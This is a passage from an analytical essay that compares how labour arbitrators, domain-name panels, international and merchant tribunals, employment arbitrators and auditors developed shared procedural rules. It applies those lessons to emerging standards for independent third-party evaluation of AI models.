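Arbitrators could develop rules of this kind only if judges let them. Shulman hoped that the courts would stay out of collective agreements altogether. Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, opposed him in this debate. According to *The Integrity of the Arbitral Process*, Cox expected judges to learn how arbitration worked and limit their own role. The outcome was closer to what Cox expected. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could enforce a promise to arbitrate grievances. In 1960 its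 rulings in three cases involving the steelworkers' union, now known as the Steelworkers Trilogy, left most decisions to the arbitrator.

The best known ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Steelworkers of America v. Warrior and Gulf Navigation Company* (1960). The company had cut the unionised workforce at an Alabama barge terminal from 42 to 23, partly by giving maintenance work to outside firms, some of which hired its former employees at lower wages. The contract excluded "matters which are strictly a function of management" from arbitration, and two lower courts held that contracting out was such a matter. The Supreme Court sent the dispute to arbitration. Justice William Douglas, citing Shulman, described a collective agreement as "a generalized code to govern a myriad of cases" that its drafters could not wholly anticipate. The arbitrator could fill gaps using the practices of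 the industry and the plant, for which the Court borrowed the phrase "common law of the shop".

In the second case, *American Manufacturing*, the Court held that a judge asked to order arbitration must not weigh the merits of the grievance, even if it looks hopeless. In the third, *Enterprise Wheel*, it held that courts must enforce an award that "draws its essence" from the agreement, even if they would have read the agreement differently. It added that an arbitrator may not dispense "his own brand of industrial justice".

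The common law of the shop means the customs of a particular plant or industry, such as who paints the storeroom or how long the wash-up break lasts. Rules about proof, notice and proportion, by contrast, apply across many industries. The Trilogy protected the arbitrators who were working out these rules, but did not create the rules.

In *John Wiley & Sons v. Livingston* (1964), a publisher that had absorbed a smaller, unionised firm argued that it need not arbitrate because the union had skipped the early steps of the grievance procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court left the arbitrator to decide whether this barred arbitration, because procedural questions are often hard to separate from the merits and a separate lawsuit about them would cause delay. In 1966 the Court cited *Wiley* in stating that a collective agreement is "not an ordinary contract for the purchase of goods and services".

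In *Paperworkers v. Misco* (1987), a paper company had dismissed a machine operator after police found him in a car in its car park with a lit marijuana cigarette in the ashtray. The police had also found traces of marijuana in his own car, but the company learned of this only after dismissing him. The arbitrator refused to consider the traces, because they could not have been a reason for the dismissal, and reinstated the man. The Supreme Court let the award stand. It held that even if the arbitrator was wrong to exclude the evidence, a court could not overturn the award for that unless he had acted in bad faith or made an error so gross that it amounted to misconduct.

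Lower courts were sometimes less restrained. In 1988 a federal appeals court set aside two awards involving S.D. Warren, another paper company, in which arbitrators had reduced dismissals for drug offences to suspensions. The judges thought the negotiated work rules plainly gave the company the right to dismiss. Dunsford found this hard to reconcile with *Misco*, in which the Supreme Court had held that courts may not reject an award because the arbitrator misread the contract.

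Judicial deference gave arbitrators freedom, but it also meant that no higher court would make them agree. Two arbitrators could rule in opposite ways on the same sort of evidence, and judges would enforce both awards. Any common procedures had to come from within the profession and from the people who hired arbitrators.

### What drew arbitrators together

Arbitrators could copy one another because they could read one another's awards. Commercial publishers began to print selected awards in the 1940s, and an arbitrator with an unfamiliar problem could look up how others had handled it. Shulman insisted that an award from another company had no authority as precedent, but was useful for its reasoning or as evidence of what other companies did. Lawyers use the term "persuasive precedent" for an earlier decision that people tend to follow but are not bound by.

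Shulman thought that a form of precedent within one company was inevitable and desirable, since workers and foremen need to know where they stand and would soon lose faith in an umpire who kept changing his mind. Precedent depends on arbitrators giving reasons, because an award without an opinion shows only who won. Some people wanted awards without opinions to prevent precedents from building up.

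The National Academy of Arbitrators, founded in 1947, gave arbitrators a place to discuss their work. Many of its early members had worked for the War Labor Board. Dunsford assumes that members talked about interesting cases in the corridor, even if just cause was missing from the formal programme in the early years. The Academy also invited criticism. At its 1979 meeting, William Saxton, a lawyer, presented a collection of bad awards. In one, the arbitrator had reinstated a worker caught with company property in his lunch box, because the company had not read him his Miranda rights (the warning that American police give to suspects) before making him open it. In another, the arbitrator had excused a worker who swore at a supervisor, because the word he used was not profane by the dictionary's definition. Academy members regarded these awards as aberrations, and the talk gave arbitrators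 who heard it a good reason to avoid making similar ones.

In 1951 the Academy and the American Arbitration Association issued a code of ethics and procedural standards. In 1974 they and the federal mediation service replaced it with a code of professional responsibility. The 1974 code requires arbitrators to disclose relationships that might cast doubt on their impartiality, give both sides a fair and adequate hearing, and issue awards promptly. Within those limits, it mostly leaves procedure to the parties. The code therefore made arbitrators' conduct more uniform than their rulings on evidence or proof.

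Treatises made the published awards usable. Frank and Edna Elkouri's *How Arbitration Works*, first published in 1952, sorts awards by subject and describes how arbitrators usually handle each problem. An advocate can look up the usual rule and expect an arbitrator she has never met to know it. A treatise can also strengthen the pattern it describes, because an arbitrator who reads that most of her colleagues put the burden of proof on the employer has an easy reason to do the same. If the description is wrong, the error can spread in the same way, as Dunsford feared would happen with the seven tests. Koven and Smith's 1985 commentary, *Just Cause: The Seven Tests*, is organized entirely around Daugherty's questions.

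Arbitrators also learned from each other in person. There is no general licence or entrance examination for the work. After the generation that trained at the War Labor Board, many newcomers began by assisting an established arbitrator, sitting in on hearings and drafting opinions until unions and employers would trust them with their own cases. They picked up habits that were not written in any contract, such as asking the employer to present its evidence first in a dismissal case. They also picked up their mentors' peculiarities, so apprenticeship alone could have produced several rival schools.

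The parties' power to choose their arbitrator may have been the most important influence, because it affected even arbitrators who never went to a meeting or read a treatise. When the two sides cannot agree on an arbitrator, an agency typically sends them a list, and they take turns striking off names until one is left. The contract in *Warrior and Gulf* provided for a list from the federal conciliation service. Unions and large employers arbitrate often, so they have reason to study the people on these lists and to remember a bad experience. Dunsford writes that the need to remain acceptable "exerts a gravitational pull" towards conventional judgement. Shulman wrote that parties who are not satisfied with an arbitrator's work "can readily dispense with him".

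This pressure favours the procedures both sides have come to expect, which may not be the fairest or most accurate. It can also tempt arbitrators to give each side something. Mignin complained of compromise awards intended to appease everyone. New arbitrators are at a disadvantage too, because they have no past awards to show whether they are safe to choose. Saxton warned in 1979 that eccentric rulings on just cause had made unions and employers more reluctant to try new arbitrators.

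### Where arbitrators still differ

Arbitrators agree that the employer has to prove its case in a dismissal, but they have never agreed on how strong the proof must be. Many ask only whether the worker more likely than not did what the company alleges. Others want clear and convincing evidence, especially if the allegation is theft or another crime that could make it harder for the worker to find another job, and some have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. An arbitrator who is 70 per cent sure that a cashier stole from the till would uphold the dismissal under the first standard and probably reinstate the cashier under either of the others.

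In 1964 Daugherty wrote that the evidence before the company's investigator need not be "preponderant", meaning more likely than not to be right. By 1972 he had dropped that word, and Dunsford could not tell whether Daugherty now expected stronger evidence.

Arbitrators also differ about penalties. Daugherty thought leniency was up to the employer. If a company dismissed a long-serving worker with a clean record for being drunk on the job, the arbitrator should normally let the decision stand, even if she would have chosen a lighter penalty. Other arbitrators decide for themselves whether the penalty was reasonable. *Working at the margins of just cause* argues that the profession has moved from the first approach towards the second. If so, arbitrators might have upheld a dismissal in one decade and overturned the same dismissal in a later one, under a contract with identical wording.

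Arbitrators have no common remedy for a botched investigation. Some cancel the punishment, some reduce it, and others ignore the mistake if it didn't harm the worker. The National Academy of Arbitrators' *Just cause across industries* lists a survey of members about when they would reduce discipline because the employer had denied a worker due process.

Even the arbitrator's basic role varied between companies. At Chrysler the umpire judged cases after the parties had investigated them, while General Motors and Ford began with umpires who also mediated. Shulman, at the company where he was umpire, faced repeated disputes about which trade should do which job, under a contract that listed the trades without describing their work. He could find no sensible way to divide the work between them. He let the cases pile up, without asking the parties first but with their tolerance, until both sides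 agreed to merge the trades into one and adjust the pay. They recorded the deal as a decision by the umpire. Most lawyers would be alarmed if a judge did this, but Shulman thought it was safe because either side could replace him.

The weight of earlier awards is also unsettled. The 1974 code leaves it mainly to the parties, who can specify in their contract or at the hearing how far the arbitrator should rely on other awards. An award between the same union and employer on the same clause usually carries a lot of weight. An award between other parties may persuade the arbitrator, but she is free to ignore it.

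It is hard to measure how often arbitrators follow one another. Published awards are the easiest to study, but they may be more carefully reasoned and contain more citations than unpublished ones. *Is Labor Arbitration Lawless?* tries to avoid this problem by using several hundred awards from a single decade, including unpublished ones, which earlier collections had left out. Even a complete count of citations would be hard to interpret, because an arbitrator may cite an earlier award only to support a decision already made, or may follow a mentor's practice, such as making the employer prove its case, without citing anyone.

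## When have other private adjudicators reached shared rules?

Labour arbitrators could read one another's awards, and they worked for unions and employers that kept returning with new cases. Their history alone cannot show which advantage brought their procedures together. Other private decision-makers have had only one of these advantages, or neither. Domain-name panels, international arbitrators, merchants' tribunals and American employment arbitrators all had to work out much of their procedure for themselves. Financial auditing is the established profession closest to AI evaluation, although auditors do not decide disputes. In each field it helps to know whether decision-makers publish their decisions, who appoints them, whether the same parties return, and whether anyone has written down the shared rules.

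### Domain-name disputes

If a stranger registers a shoe company's name followed by "-outlet.com" and sells fake shoes from the site, the company can sue or use the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which everyone who registers a .com name has to accept. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, created the policy in 1999, and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, adopted it. A panel of one or three experts reads both sides' written arguments and can order the name transferred to the company. The company must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith.

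CircleID's *Dead Ends* (2019) calls the policy's provisions "minimalist" and says panellists constantly test and refine the principles they have built on those provisions. Neither the policy nor its procedural rules specify how strong the company's proof must be, whether a panellist may look at the website herself, or how to handle an extra argument nobody requested.

Panels worked out answers to all three. WIPO collects such answers in a guide called the Overview. The 2017 edition reports that panels decide on the balance of probabilities and may do limited research in public records, such as visiting the disputed site. A party that submits an extra argument should explain why it could not have done so earlier. In the current edition, 22 of the 64 questions are about procedure.

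Panellists could follow one another's decisions because the policy requires nearly every decision to be published in full, and WIPO provides a searchable index. WIPO has processed over 80,000 cases, with nearly 500 experts as panellists, and the current Overview cites more than 1,400 of their decisions. WIPO discusses the Overview with panellists at meetings in Geneva, and some of the most experienced review it informally. Neither the Overview nor an earlier decision binds a panel. According to CircleID, the Overview reinforces a consensus once panels have clearly reached one, so it mostly recorded existing practice.

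The Overview has also recorded disagreement. WIPO spent a year and a half on the 2011 edition. *The domain-dispute bible updated* (O'Raghallaigh) reports that this edition describes the consensus on recurring questions and explains the competing positions where there is none. It gives two views on websites that criticise a company. Some panels held that the right to criticise did not include the right to use the company's exact name as the address. Others allowed this if the site was fair and non-commercial. Conventus Law (2017) noted that the next edition no longer separated differing views so clearly. Newcomers may find that later edition easier to apply, but they are less likely to learn from it where panels still differ.

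When WIPO announced version 3.1 of its guide in 2026, it wrote that the earlier consensus views had "largely stood the test of time". WIPO is not a neutral judge of this, because it designed the policy, writes the guide and appoints most of the panellists in its own cases. Panellists who want another appointment have a reason to follow the guide, so the stability of the consensus partly reflects WIPO's influence.

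Consistent decisions can also favour one side. The trademark owner chooses which approved organisation will run the case, and those organisations compete for business. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found in his 2001 study *Fair.com?* that trademark owners won about 83 per cent of cases before a single panellist, whom the organisation appoints, and about 60 per cent before panels of three, which both sides help to choose. Part of the gap probably arose because domain-name holders with a good defence are more willing to pay for a larger panel, and because many holders in single-panellist cases never reply. But Geist's figures were still a fair reason to ask whether the panels were converging on rules that favoured trademark owners.

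More recently, a review by WIPO and the ICA (2025) brought together experts from around the world and identified areas of consensus on how to update the policy. The ICA (Internet Commerce Association) represents domain name investors, who often defend their names against trademark owners. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore better evidence of a shared view than a WIPO publication alone would be.

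### International arbitration

Companies that trade across borders often agree to arbitrate disputes because neither side trusts the other's courts. Each side typically names one arbitrator, and the two arbitrators or an institution choose a third to preside. Foreign investors use a similar process to bring claims against governments, and athletes use one to challenge their federations. Tribunals in these systems do not have to follow earlier tribunals' decisions.

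Kaufmann-Kohler (2007), in *Arbitral Precedent*, examined how far tribunals follow earlier awards. Weidemaier (2010), in *Toward a Theory of Precedent in Arbitration*, reports her figures alongside those of other researchers. Of 100 commercial awards that applied the United Nations convention on the sale of goods, only 6 cited another award. In a separate survey of International Chamber of Commerce awards, about 15 per cent did. By contrast, 77.7 per cent of investment tribunals cited at least one other case between 1990 and 2006. Kaufmann-Kohler also found that sports tribunals relied increasingly on earlier sports awards.

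The publication of awards explains part of the difference. *Lex Sportiva and Lex Ludica* (Foster, 2012) reports that most Court of Arbitration for Sport awards are now published, and that most investment awards become public because both sides consent or one side releases them. Companies keep most commercial awards private.

Kaufmann-Kohler's own explanation is that some fields need precedent more than others. *Arbitral Precedent in England and Wales* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2019) summarises this as arbitrators playing a smaller part in making rules where the legal system is already well developed. Two companies that disagree about a faulty turbine mainly need someone to read their contract and find out why the turbine failed. National law, with centuries of court decisions behind it, probably answers any legal question that arises. Athletes, by contrast, compete under the same rules all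 over the world, so a system that bans one swimmer for two years and another for four for the same offence has failed at its main task.

Investment treaties create a different need because they promise foreign investors "fair and equitable" treatment without defining it, and no higher court exists to do so. Tribunals at first hesitated to rely on one another's awards. In 1984 the tribunal in *Amco v. Indonesia* discussed an earlier award but added the caution "to the extent to which it is a precedent". By 2007 the tribunal in *Saipem v. Bangladesh* believed it had "a duty to adopt solutions established in a series of consistent cases" unless it had compelling reasons not to. Kaufmann-Kohler presided over that tribunal, so she helped create the practice she described as a scholar.

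Weidemaier thinks such overlaps are part of the explanation. Investment arbitrators are a small elite, and many are also professors or represent clients in other cases, so they can promote an idea in an article, argue for it as counsel and apply it in an award. They also had a reason to discuss earlier awards at length, because doing so could show that they were applying common principles. Critics complained that private arbitrators were judging governments' policies case by case, with a financial interest in favouring the investors who bring the claims. It can also be hard to force a state to pay, so a tribunal depends on others seeing its award as legitimate.

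Investment tribunals often cite one another but still reach contradictory decisions, and some scholars want an appeal body to resolve the conflicts. Commercial arbitrators may also have good reasons not to cite each other. Weidemaier points out that citing other awards can reassure the parties that the arbitrator is in the mainstream, but relying on them heavily may suggest that she is not using the judgement the parties are paying for. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the High Court in England could even undo a consensus by hearing an appeal on a point of law and rejecting an interpretation that several tribunals had applied consistently.

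In the International Chamber of Commerce survey, the few commercial awards that cited other awards mostly did so on jurisdiction and procedure. An arbitrator can look up what counts as a breach of contract in national law, but she will find much less there about how to run a hearing between lawyers from different legal traditions.

### The IBA Rules on evidence

An American lawyer expects to obtain large numbers of the other side's internal documents before a hearing, while a German lawyer expects each side to submit the documents that support its own case and may regard the American's request as a fishing expedition. The contract seldom says how the parties should exchange documents, and the usual arbitration rules leave it to the tribunal.

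Arbitrators gradually reached a compromise, and the International Bar Association (IBA) wrote it down. It issued its first rules on evidence in 1983, replaced them in 1999 and revised them in 2010 and 2020. Under the current IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence, a party may ask for a particular document or a narrow category of documents, but must explain why they are relevant and could affect the outcome. The other side may object on specified grounds, such as legal privilege, an unreasonable burden or commercial secrecy, and the tribunal decides. If a party withholds a document without a satisfactory explanation, the tribunal may draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues want AI evaluators to do.

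The rules apply only if the parties or the tribunal adopt them, but many tribunals use them as guidance without formally adopting them. Practitioners also use the Redfern Schedule, a table named after the English arbitrator Alan Redfern that lists each requested document, the reason for the request, the objection and the tribunal's ruling. They adopted it voluntarily because it saved both sides a long exchange of letters.

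The IBA Rules narrowed the differences, but tribunals can still disagree about whether a document request is narrow enough or an objection is justified. In 2018 a group of practitioners, many of them from civil-law countries, launched the rival Prague Rules because they thought the IBA compromise had moved too close to American practice. The Prague Rules encourage tribunals to avoid document requests as far as possible. Parties can now choose between two written models, which is still much better than learning the arbitrator's preferences halfway through a case.

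### Merchant tribunals

Some trades run their own tribunals, with experienced traders as judges. Lisa Bernstein, a law professor, studied several and found that a tribunal can work well even when its decisions are hard to predict.

Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of New York's diamond trade describes how members of the Diamond Dealers Club take their disputes to fellow dealers whom they elect as arbitrators. According to Weidemaier, the proceedings are secret and the arbitrators generally give no reasons. The club's bylaws set out the customs of the trade, but past decisions are poor predictors of future ones. Dealers accept this because they need the club more than they need case law. They often hand over valuable stones on trust, and a dealer who ignored an award would soon lose everyone's trust. The same dealers constantly return to arbitration, but this has produced no visible common rules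 beyond those in the bylaws.

The American cotton trade relies much more heavily on detailed written rules. In her 2001 study, Bernstein found that most domestic cotton contracts incorporate one of several privately drafted sets of rules and send disputes to the trade's own tribunals. In a 1996 study of the grain and feed trade, where the association publishes written arbitration decisions, she found that arbitrators usually applied the contract and the trade rules as written and seldom relied on unwritten custom. Merchants may be flexible with a customer they hope to keep, but when the relationship has broken down, they want the tribunal to enforce the written terms.

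Bernstein's 1999 article, *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy*, questions whether merchants in a trade share customs. Under American sales law, courts must interpret contracts in the light of "usages of trade", on the assumption that they do. Bernstein studied attempts by trade associations in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to write down the customs of trades such as hay, grain, textiles and silk. The merchants argued about what common terms meant and what traders normally did, and practice often varied from place to place.

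The merchants often agreed on a general idea but not on the details that decide a dispute. In an invented example, every hay dealer might accept that a buyer must complain promptly about a bad load, while dealers in one city allow two days and those in another allow ten. Each dealer could sincerely describe "prompt complaint" as the custom of the whole trade, and the disagreement would become apparent only when someone had to write down a deadline.

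Bernstein's evidence comes from a few industries more than a century ago, and she called the study preliminary. Her findings are still a good reason to distrust confident statements about what everyone in a field does. A document presented as a record of a custom may have created it, as Dunsford suspected of Daugherty's seven tests for just cause.

### Employment arbitration in the United States

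Most American workers have no union, but many of them must still accept arbitration because their employer puts a clause in the employment contract that sends future disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. According to *Privatizing Employment Law*, the use of these clauses has more than doubled since the 2000s. A large employer may arbitrate dozens of cases, but most workers will do so only once.

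Employment arbitration has some of the features that helped labour arbitrators reach shared rules. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) administers many of the cases. It requires its arbitrators to give written reasons unless the parties agree otherwise, and lawyers can search the awards online, with names removed. If readable awards were enough to produce a common law, employment arbitrators should have developed one.

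*Judging-Lite* (Weidemaier, 2012) found no support for the common belief that arbitrators create precedent whenever they write and publish reasons. The paper compared published awards from four kinds of American arbitration. Labour arbitrators often justified a decision by citing only other arbitrators. Employment arbitrators also wrote long, carefully reasoned awards, but they overwhelmingly cited judges.

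Employment arbitrators follow shared rules set by the courts, which is probably why they did not need to develop their own. A worker who alleges race discrimination, for example, relies on a statute that courts interpret every week, and both sides expect the arbitrator to apply the courts' decisions. An arbitrator who preferred another arbitrator's view might seem to be usurping the judges' role.

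Weidemaier's other two groups support this explanation. In class arbitration, where one person brings a claim on behalf of many, arbitrators had to decide whether a contract that didn't mention class claims allowed them. Courts usually left that question to the arbitrators, who looked to earlier awards for guidance. Securities arbitrators handled almost all disputes between investors and brokers, so they also faced many questions that courts hadn't answered. Their awards were public, but in one study of customer cases closed in 2003 and 2004, fewer than 5 per cent of awards contained even a brief explanation.

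A few securities arbitrators tried to change this. In a 2001 case, *Koruga v. Wang*, the parties cited twenty earlier awards, none of which explained why a broker was or wasn't liable. The arbitrators wrote a reasoned award and said they hoped other panels would do the same, so that useful precedents could develop. The figures for 2003 and 2004 suggest that hardly any did.

Citations are an imperfect measure, since arbitrators may cite an authority only to support a conclusion they have already reached. A review of Weidemaier's study, published in the online legal journal Jotwell, reports that arbitrators distinguished the earlier decision, explaining why it did not apply, in only 5.4 per cent of citations in labour awards and 9.2 per cent in employment awards. They may have had few unfavourable decisions to address, or they may have left such decisions out.

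### The Due Process Protocol

Courts supplied discrimination law but fewer rules for running an employment arbitration. The employer wrote the arbitration clause, so it could choose a distant city for the hearing, limit what the worker could find out beforehand or make her pay half the arbitrator's fee. Individual arbitrators could do little about these terms because they saw the clause only after being hired under it.

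In 1995 a task force with members from both sides of employment law, the arbitration profession and civil liberties groups agreed on a written standard, the Due Process Protocol. It gives workers the right to a representative of their choice and to the information they need to present their case. Under the Protocol, the worker and the employer should both help choose the arbitrator, who should be able to award anything a court could and should explain the decision in writing. The Protocol leaves open whether employers may require arbitration as a condition of employment, because the task force could not agree.

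The Protocol is voluntary, but the AAA and JAMS, a private company that also administers arbitrations, gave it some force by adopting its main principles and refusing cases under clauses that fell too far short of them. An employer that wanted to name either of these well-known organisations in its procedure had to accept certain minimum terms. The Protocol does not prevent employers from using a less demanding organisation or none.

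In 2011 Alexander Colvin, a labour relations scholar at Cornell, published the best-known study of the results. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* covers 3,945 cases that the AAA administered between 2003 and 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award after a hearing. In those 1,213 cases:

- Employees won 21.4 per cent of the time, a lower rate than studies had found in court trials.
- When they won, the median award was $36,500 and the average was $109,858, both well below typical court awards.
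- Cases took just under a year on average, much less time than litigation.
- Employers paid all of the arbitrator's fees in 97 per cent of cases, apart from a small filing fee.

Colvin also found that employees did significantly worse against employers that appeared in more than one case. Larger employers may have better lawyers, keep better records and settle the claims they expect to lose, so this difference doesn't prove that arbitrators were biased. But employees also won less often and received smaller awards when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case for the same employer. One possible reason is that arbitrators hoped for more work from the employer, though Colvin's data cannot rule out other explanations.

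Comparisons with court trials are also uncertain. Arbitrators may hear weak cases that a judge would dismiss early, which would lower workers' win rate, and workers with strong claims may settle. Even so, the figures show the limits of what the Protocol could achieve. The AAA's fee rules spared most workers the cost of arbitration, but they also meant that arbitrators' income came from employers, the party most likely to return, just as the plants in Gujarat paid their own pollution auditors. A worker with a single case, unlike a union, has to rely on her lawyer, if she has one, to know the arbitrator's record.

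### Financial auditing

In the early twentieth century, American accountants audited companies largely by professional custom. Most did broadly the same things, and for a long time few people saw a problem.

In December 1938 investors learned that the president of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica, living under the name F. Donald Coster. He and his brothers had invented a trade in crude drugs, with false invoices and customers. About $19 million of the company's reported $87 million in assets did not exist. The company's auditors, Price Waterhouse, had approved its accounts for years. They had checked the paperwork but had not inspected the stock in the warehouses or asked the supposed customers what they owed.

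The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, asked other accountants what auditors normally did. It concluded that Price Waterhouse had lacked vigilance, but that its procedures had largely matched what the profession then considered necessary. Auditors had converged on a practice that a determined fraudster could defeat. Reading more of one another's work would not have helped, because nearly all of it had the same omission.

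The profession acted quickly, and in 1939 the American Institute of Accountants told its members to observe stock counts and confirm debts with the customers who owed them. From 1941 the SEC required auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", although the profession did not draft a general set until 1947 and adopted it in 1948. The SEC's requirement gave the profession a strong reason to write general standards. California's AB 1405 similarly refers to "widely recognized industry standards" before they properly exist.

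For the next half-century, accountants wrote the standards and largely policed themselves. Large firms inspected each other's work under a system called peer review. Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean peer review report around the time Enron collapsed in December 2001.

After a second huge accounting scandal, at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in July 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, under the SEC's supervision, to register the firms that audit public companies, set their standards, inspect their work and punish violations. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the act requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor and bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

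In 2003 the new board adopted the profession's existing standards as its starting point. This suggests the immediate problem was less what the standards required than who checked that auditors followed them.

### How the cases compare

The table separates the kinds of international arbitration and the merchant tribunals, because they gave different answers to the same questions.

| Field | Published decisions? | Who appoints? | Who returns? | Who wrote the rules? | Result |
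|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Nearly all, with reasons | The administering body, or both sides for a panel of three | Trademark owners, investors and panellists | WIPO, after panels had decided many cases | Broad consensus, with some open disputes |
| Sports and investment arbitration | Most, with reasons | Usually both sides, with a neutral chair | Federations, states, lawyers and arbitrators | Mostly the tribunals, award by award | Frequent use of precedent, but investment awards still conflict |
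| Commercial arbitration | Few | Usually both sides, with a neutral chair | Law firms and arbitrators | The IBA, for evidence | Little precedent on substance, more similar procedure |
| Diamond trade | No, and generally no reasons | Club members elect arbitrators | Almost everyone | The club, in its bylaws | Past decisions predict little |
| Grain and feed trade | Yes, with reasons | The trade association | Most traders | The trade association | Arbitrators apply the written rules |
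| Employment arbitration | Many, with reasons | Formally both sides, but the employer writes the clause | Mainly large employers | Courts on substance, a task force on procedure | Arbitrators follow judges, and repeat employers do better |
| Financial auditing | A short opinion, not the working papers | The company, through independent directors since 2002 | The same company and auditor every year | The profession, later a public board | Uniform practice, with a serious omission before 1939 |

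### When practice was enough

These fields differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but they do rule out some simple explanations. Publication alone did not produce common rules in securities arbitration, and regular contact between the same people did not produce predictable decisions in the diamond trade. Decision-makers developed shared rules from practice mainly under these conditions:

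1. They could read the reasons for earlier decisions as well as the results. Domain-name panellists had thousands of explained decisions to work with, while most securities arbitrators could learn only who had won.
2. The same question kept arising, and nobody with greater authority had answered it. Class arbitrators looked to one another for this reason, and employment arbitrators mostly did not.
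3. Inconsistent decisions threatened something the decision-makers valued. Investment arbitrators needed states to keep accepting their awards, and sports tribunals had to treat rival athletes alike.
4. The people involved accepted that an earlier decision could properly guide a later one. Investment tribunals took years to reach this point. A contract can also prevent it: Weidemaier quotes a Verizon customer agreement under which nobody may use an award in any other case.
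5. Someone made the decisions easy to find and compare. WIPO did this for domain names, as publishers and treatise writers did for labour awards.

Tribunals do not seem to need repeat parties on both sides to develop common rules. Sports and domain name tribunals developed them even though an athlete or the holder of a single domain name may appear only once. Having repeat parties on both sides probably matters more for fairness than for developing common rules, because a party that expects to return has a reason to object when a practice favours its opponent. In employment arbitration, usually only the employer expects to return.

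### When it took a text or a regulator

Practice alone did not produce shared rules where decision-makers started with different habits that each considered normal. American and German lawyers could have kept their own ideas about documents for decades, and hay dealers their own ideas about terms of trade. A committee could give them a common starting point, even an optional one. Committees are especially useful for settling details such as deadlines, because people may learn from experience that they need a time limit but not whether it should be seven days or ten.

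A written text was also necessary when one side set the procedure before the decision-maker was involved. The employer's clause fixed the terms before an arbitrator saw it, so the Due Process Protocol had to work through organisations that could refuse the case. This remedy is weaker than a law, because an employer can use a different organisation, but it took effect without legislation.

Financial auditing needed a regulator because the people who relied on audits had almost no way to correct bad ones. Investors did not choose the auditor, could not see its working papers and usually discovered a bad audit only after losing money. The companies that chose the auditor had little reason to demand a tougher audit. In 1939 the profession could fix its own standards under pressure from the SEC, because honest auditors gained from closing an obvious gap. By 2002 it had detailed standards but no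 convincing way to enforce them against its largest firms, so Congress gave enforcement to a body the firms did not control.

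## Are evaluators' procedures becoming uniform?

By late 2026, evaluators' vocabulary was converging, though less than it first seems, and evaluators, developers and governments had published overlapping guidance on how to test a model and report the results. But evaluators who share a vocabulary can follow different rules, and those who endorse the same written rules can run their audits differently. What happens in an audit still depends largely on the terms each developer accepts.

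### Vocabulary

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on third-party AI evaluation. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers agreed that the field needed shared terms and more standardised, better coordinated evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum and OpenAI describe the purpose of third-party assessments in nearly the same words. In August 2025, the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gave the purpose as confirming "evaluations or claims on critical safety capabilities and mitigations". Three months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that such assessments "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations". This is weak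 evidence of convergence, because OpenAI helped found the Forum and may have borrowed its language.

The same word can also cover different work. In November 2025 OpenAI treated an assessment as a kind of evaluation. In a glossary published six months later, it defined an evaluation as a single test and an assessment as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents, interviews and a review of the company's processes. The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party" broadly enough that some open-ended assessments can involve a developer's own staff, if those staff are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues would not call that an audit. If a law required a "third-party assessment" without defining the term, one developer might arrange a few days of queries and another several months of interviews.

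### What evaluators wrote

The closest thing evaluators have to a standard of their own is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz et al., version 1, updated 4 December 2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators need at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The Forum's members would benefit from all of these conditions, and from a standard that marks them as credible.

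The AI Evaluator Forum applied similar ideas to embedded assessments in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published on 18 September 2026. According to its page, the letter has more than 100 signatories. The figure of more than 200 is probably a later count for the same letter, since both descriptions include a request that developers admit several evaluation groups.

The signatories want every frontier developer to embed evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. A frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on the findings. Under this wording, a developer can pay for the audit itself, but selling the developer something else counts against an evaluator. The signatories also want evaluators to disclose their methods, findings,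 access and terms, and want developers to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, thinks AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the invented example of an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is testing and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. He also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they test but does not expressly forbid such a competitor from controlling them. He adds that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

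The September letter partly answers the objection about control, at least for embedded evaluators, because a frontier developer's rivals are normally frontier developers too. His complaint that an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back is harder to answer. A voluntary standard can require evaluators to disclose that they depend on future access, but the developer still decides whether to grant it.

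### What developers wrote

The Frontier Model Forum says its report describes what its member companies do or have considered doing. It acknowledges that both the companies and outside assessors differ in their aims and methods, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It recommends that companies engage assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to be informative, and provide only the information necessary.

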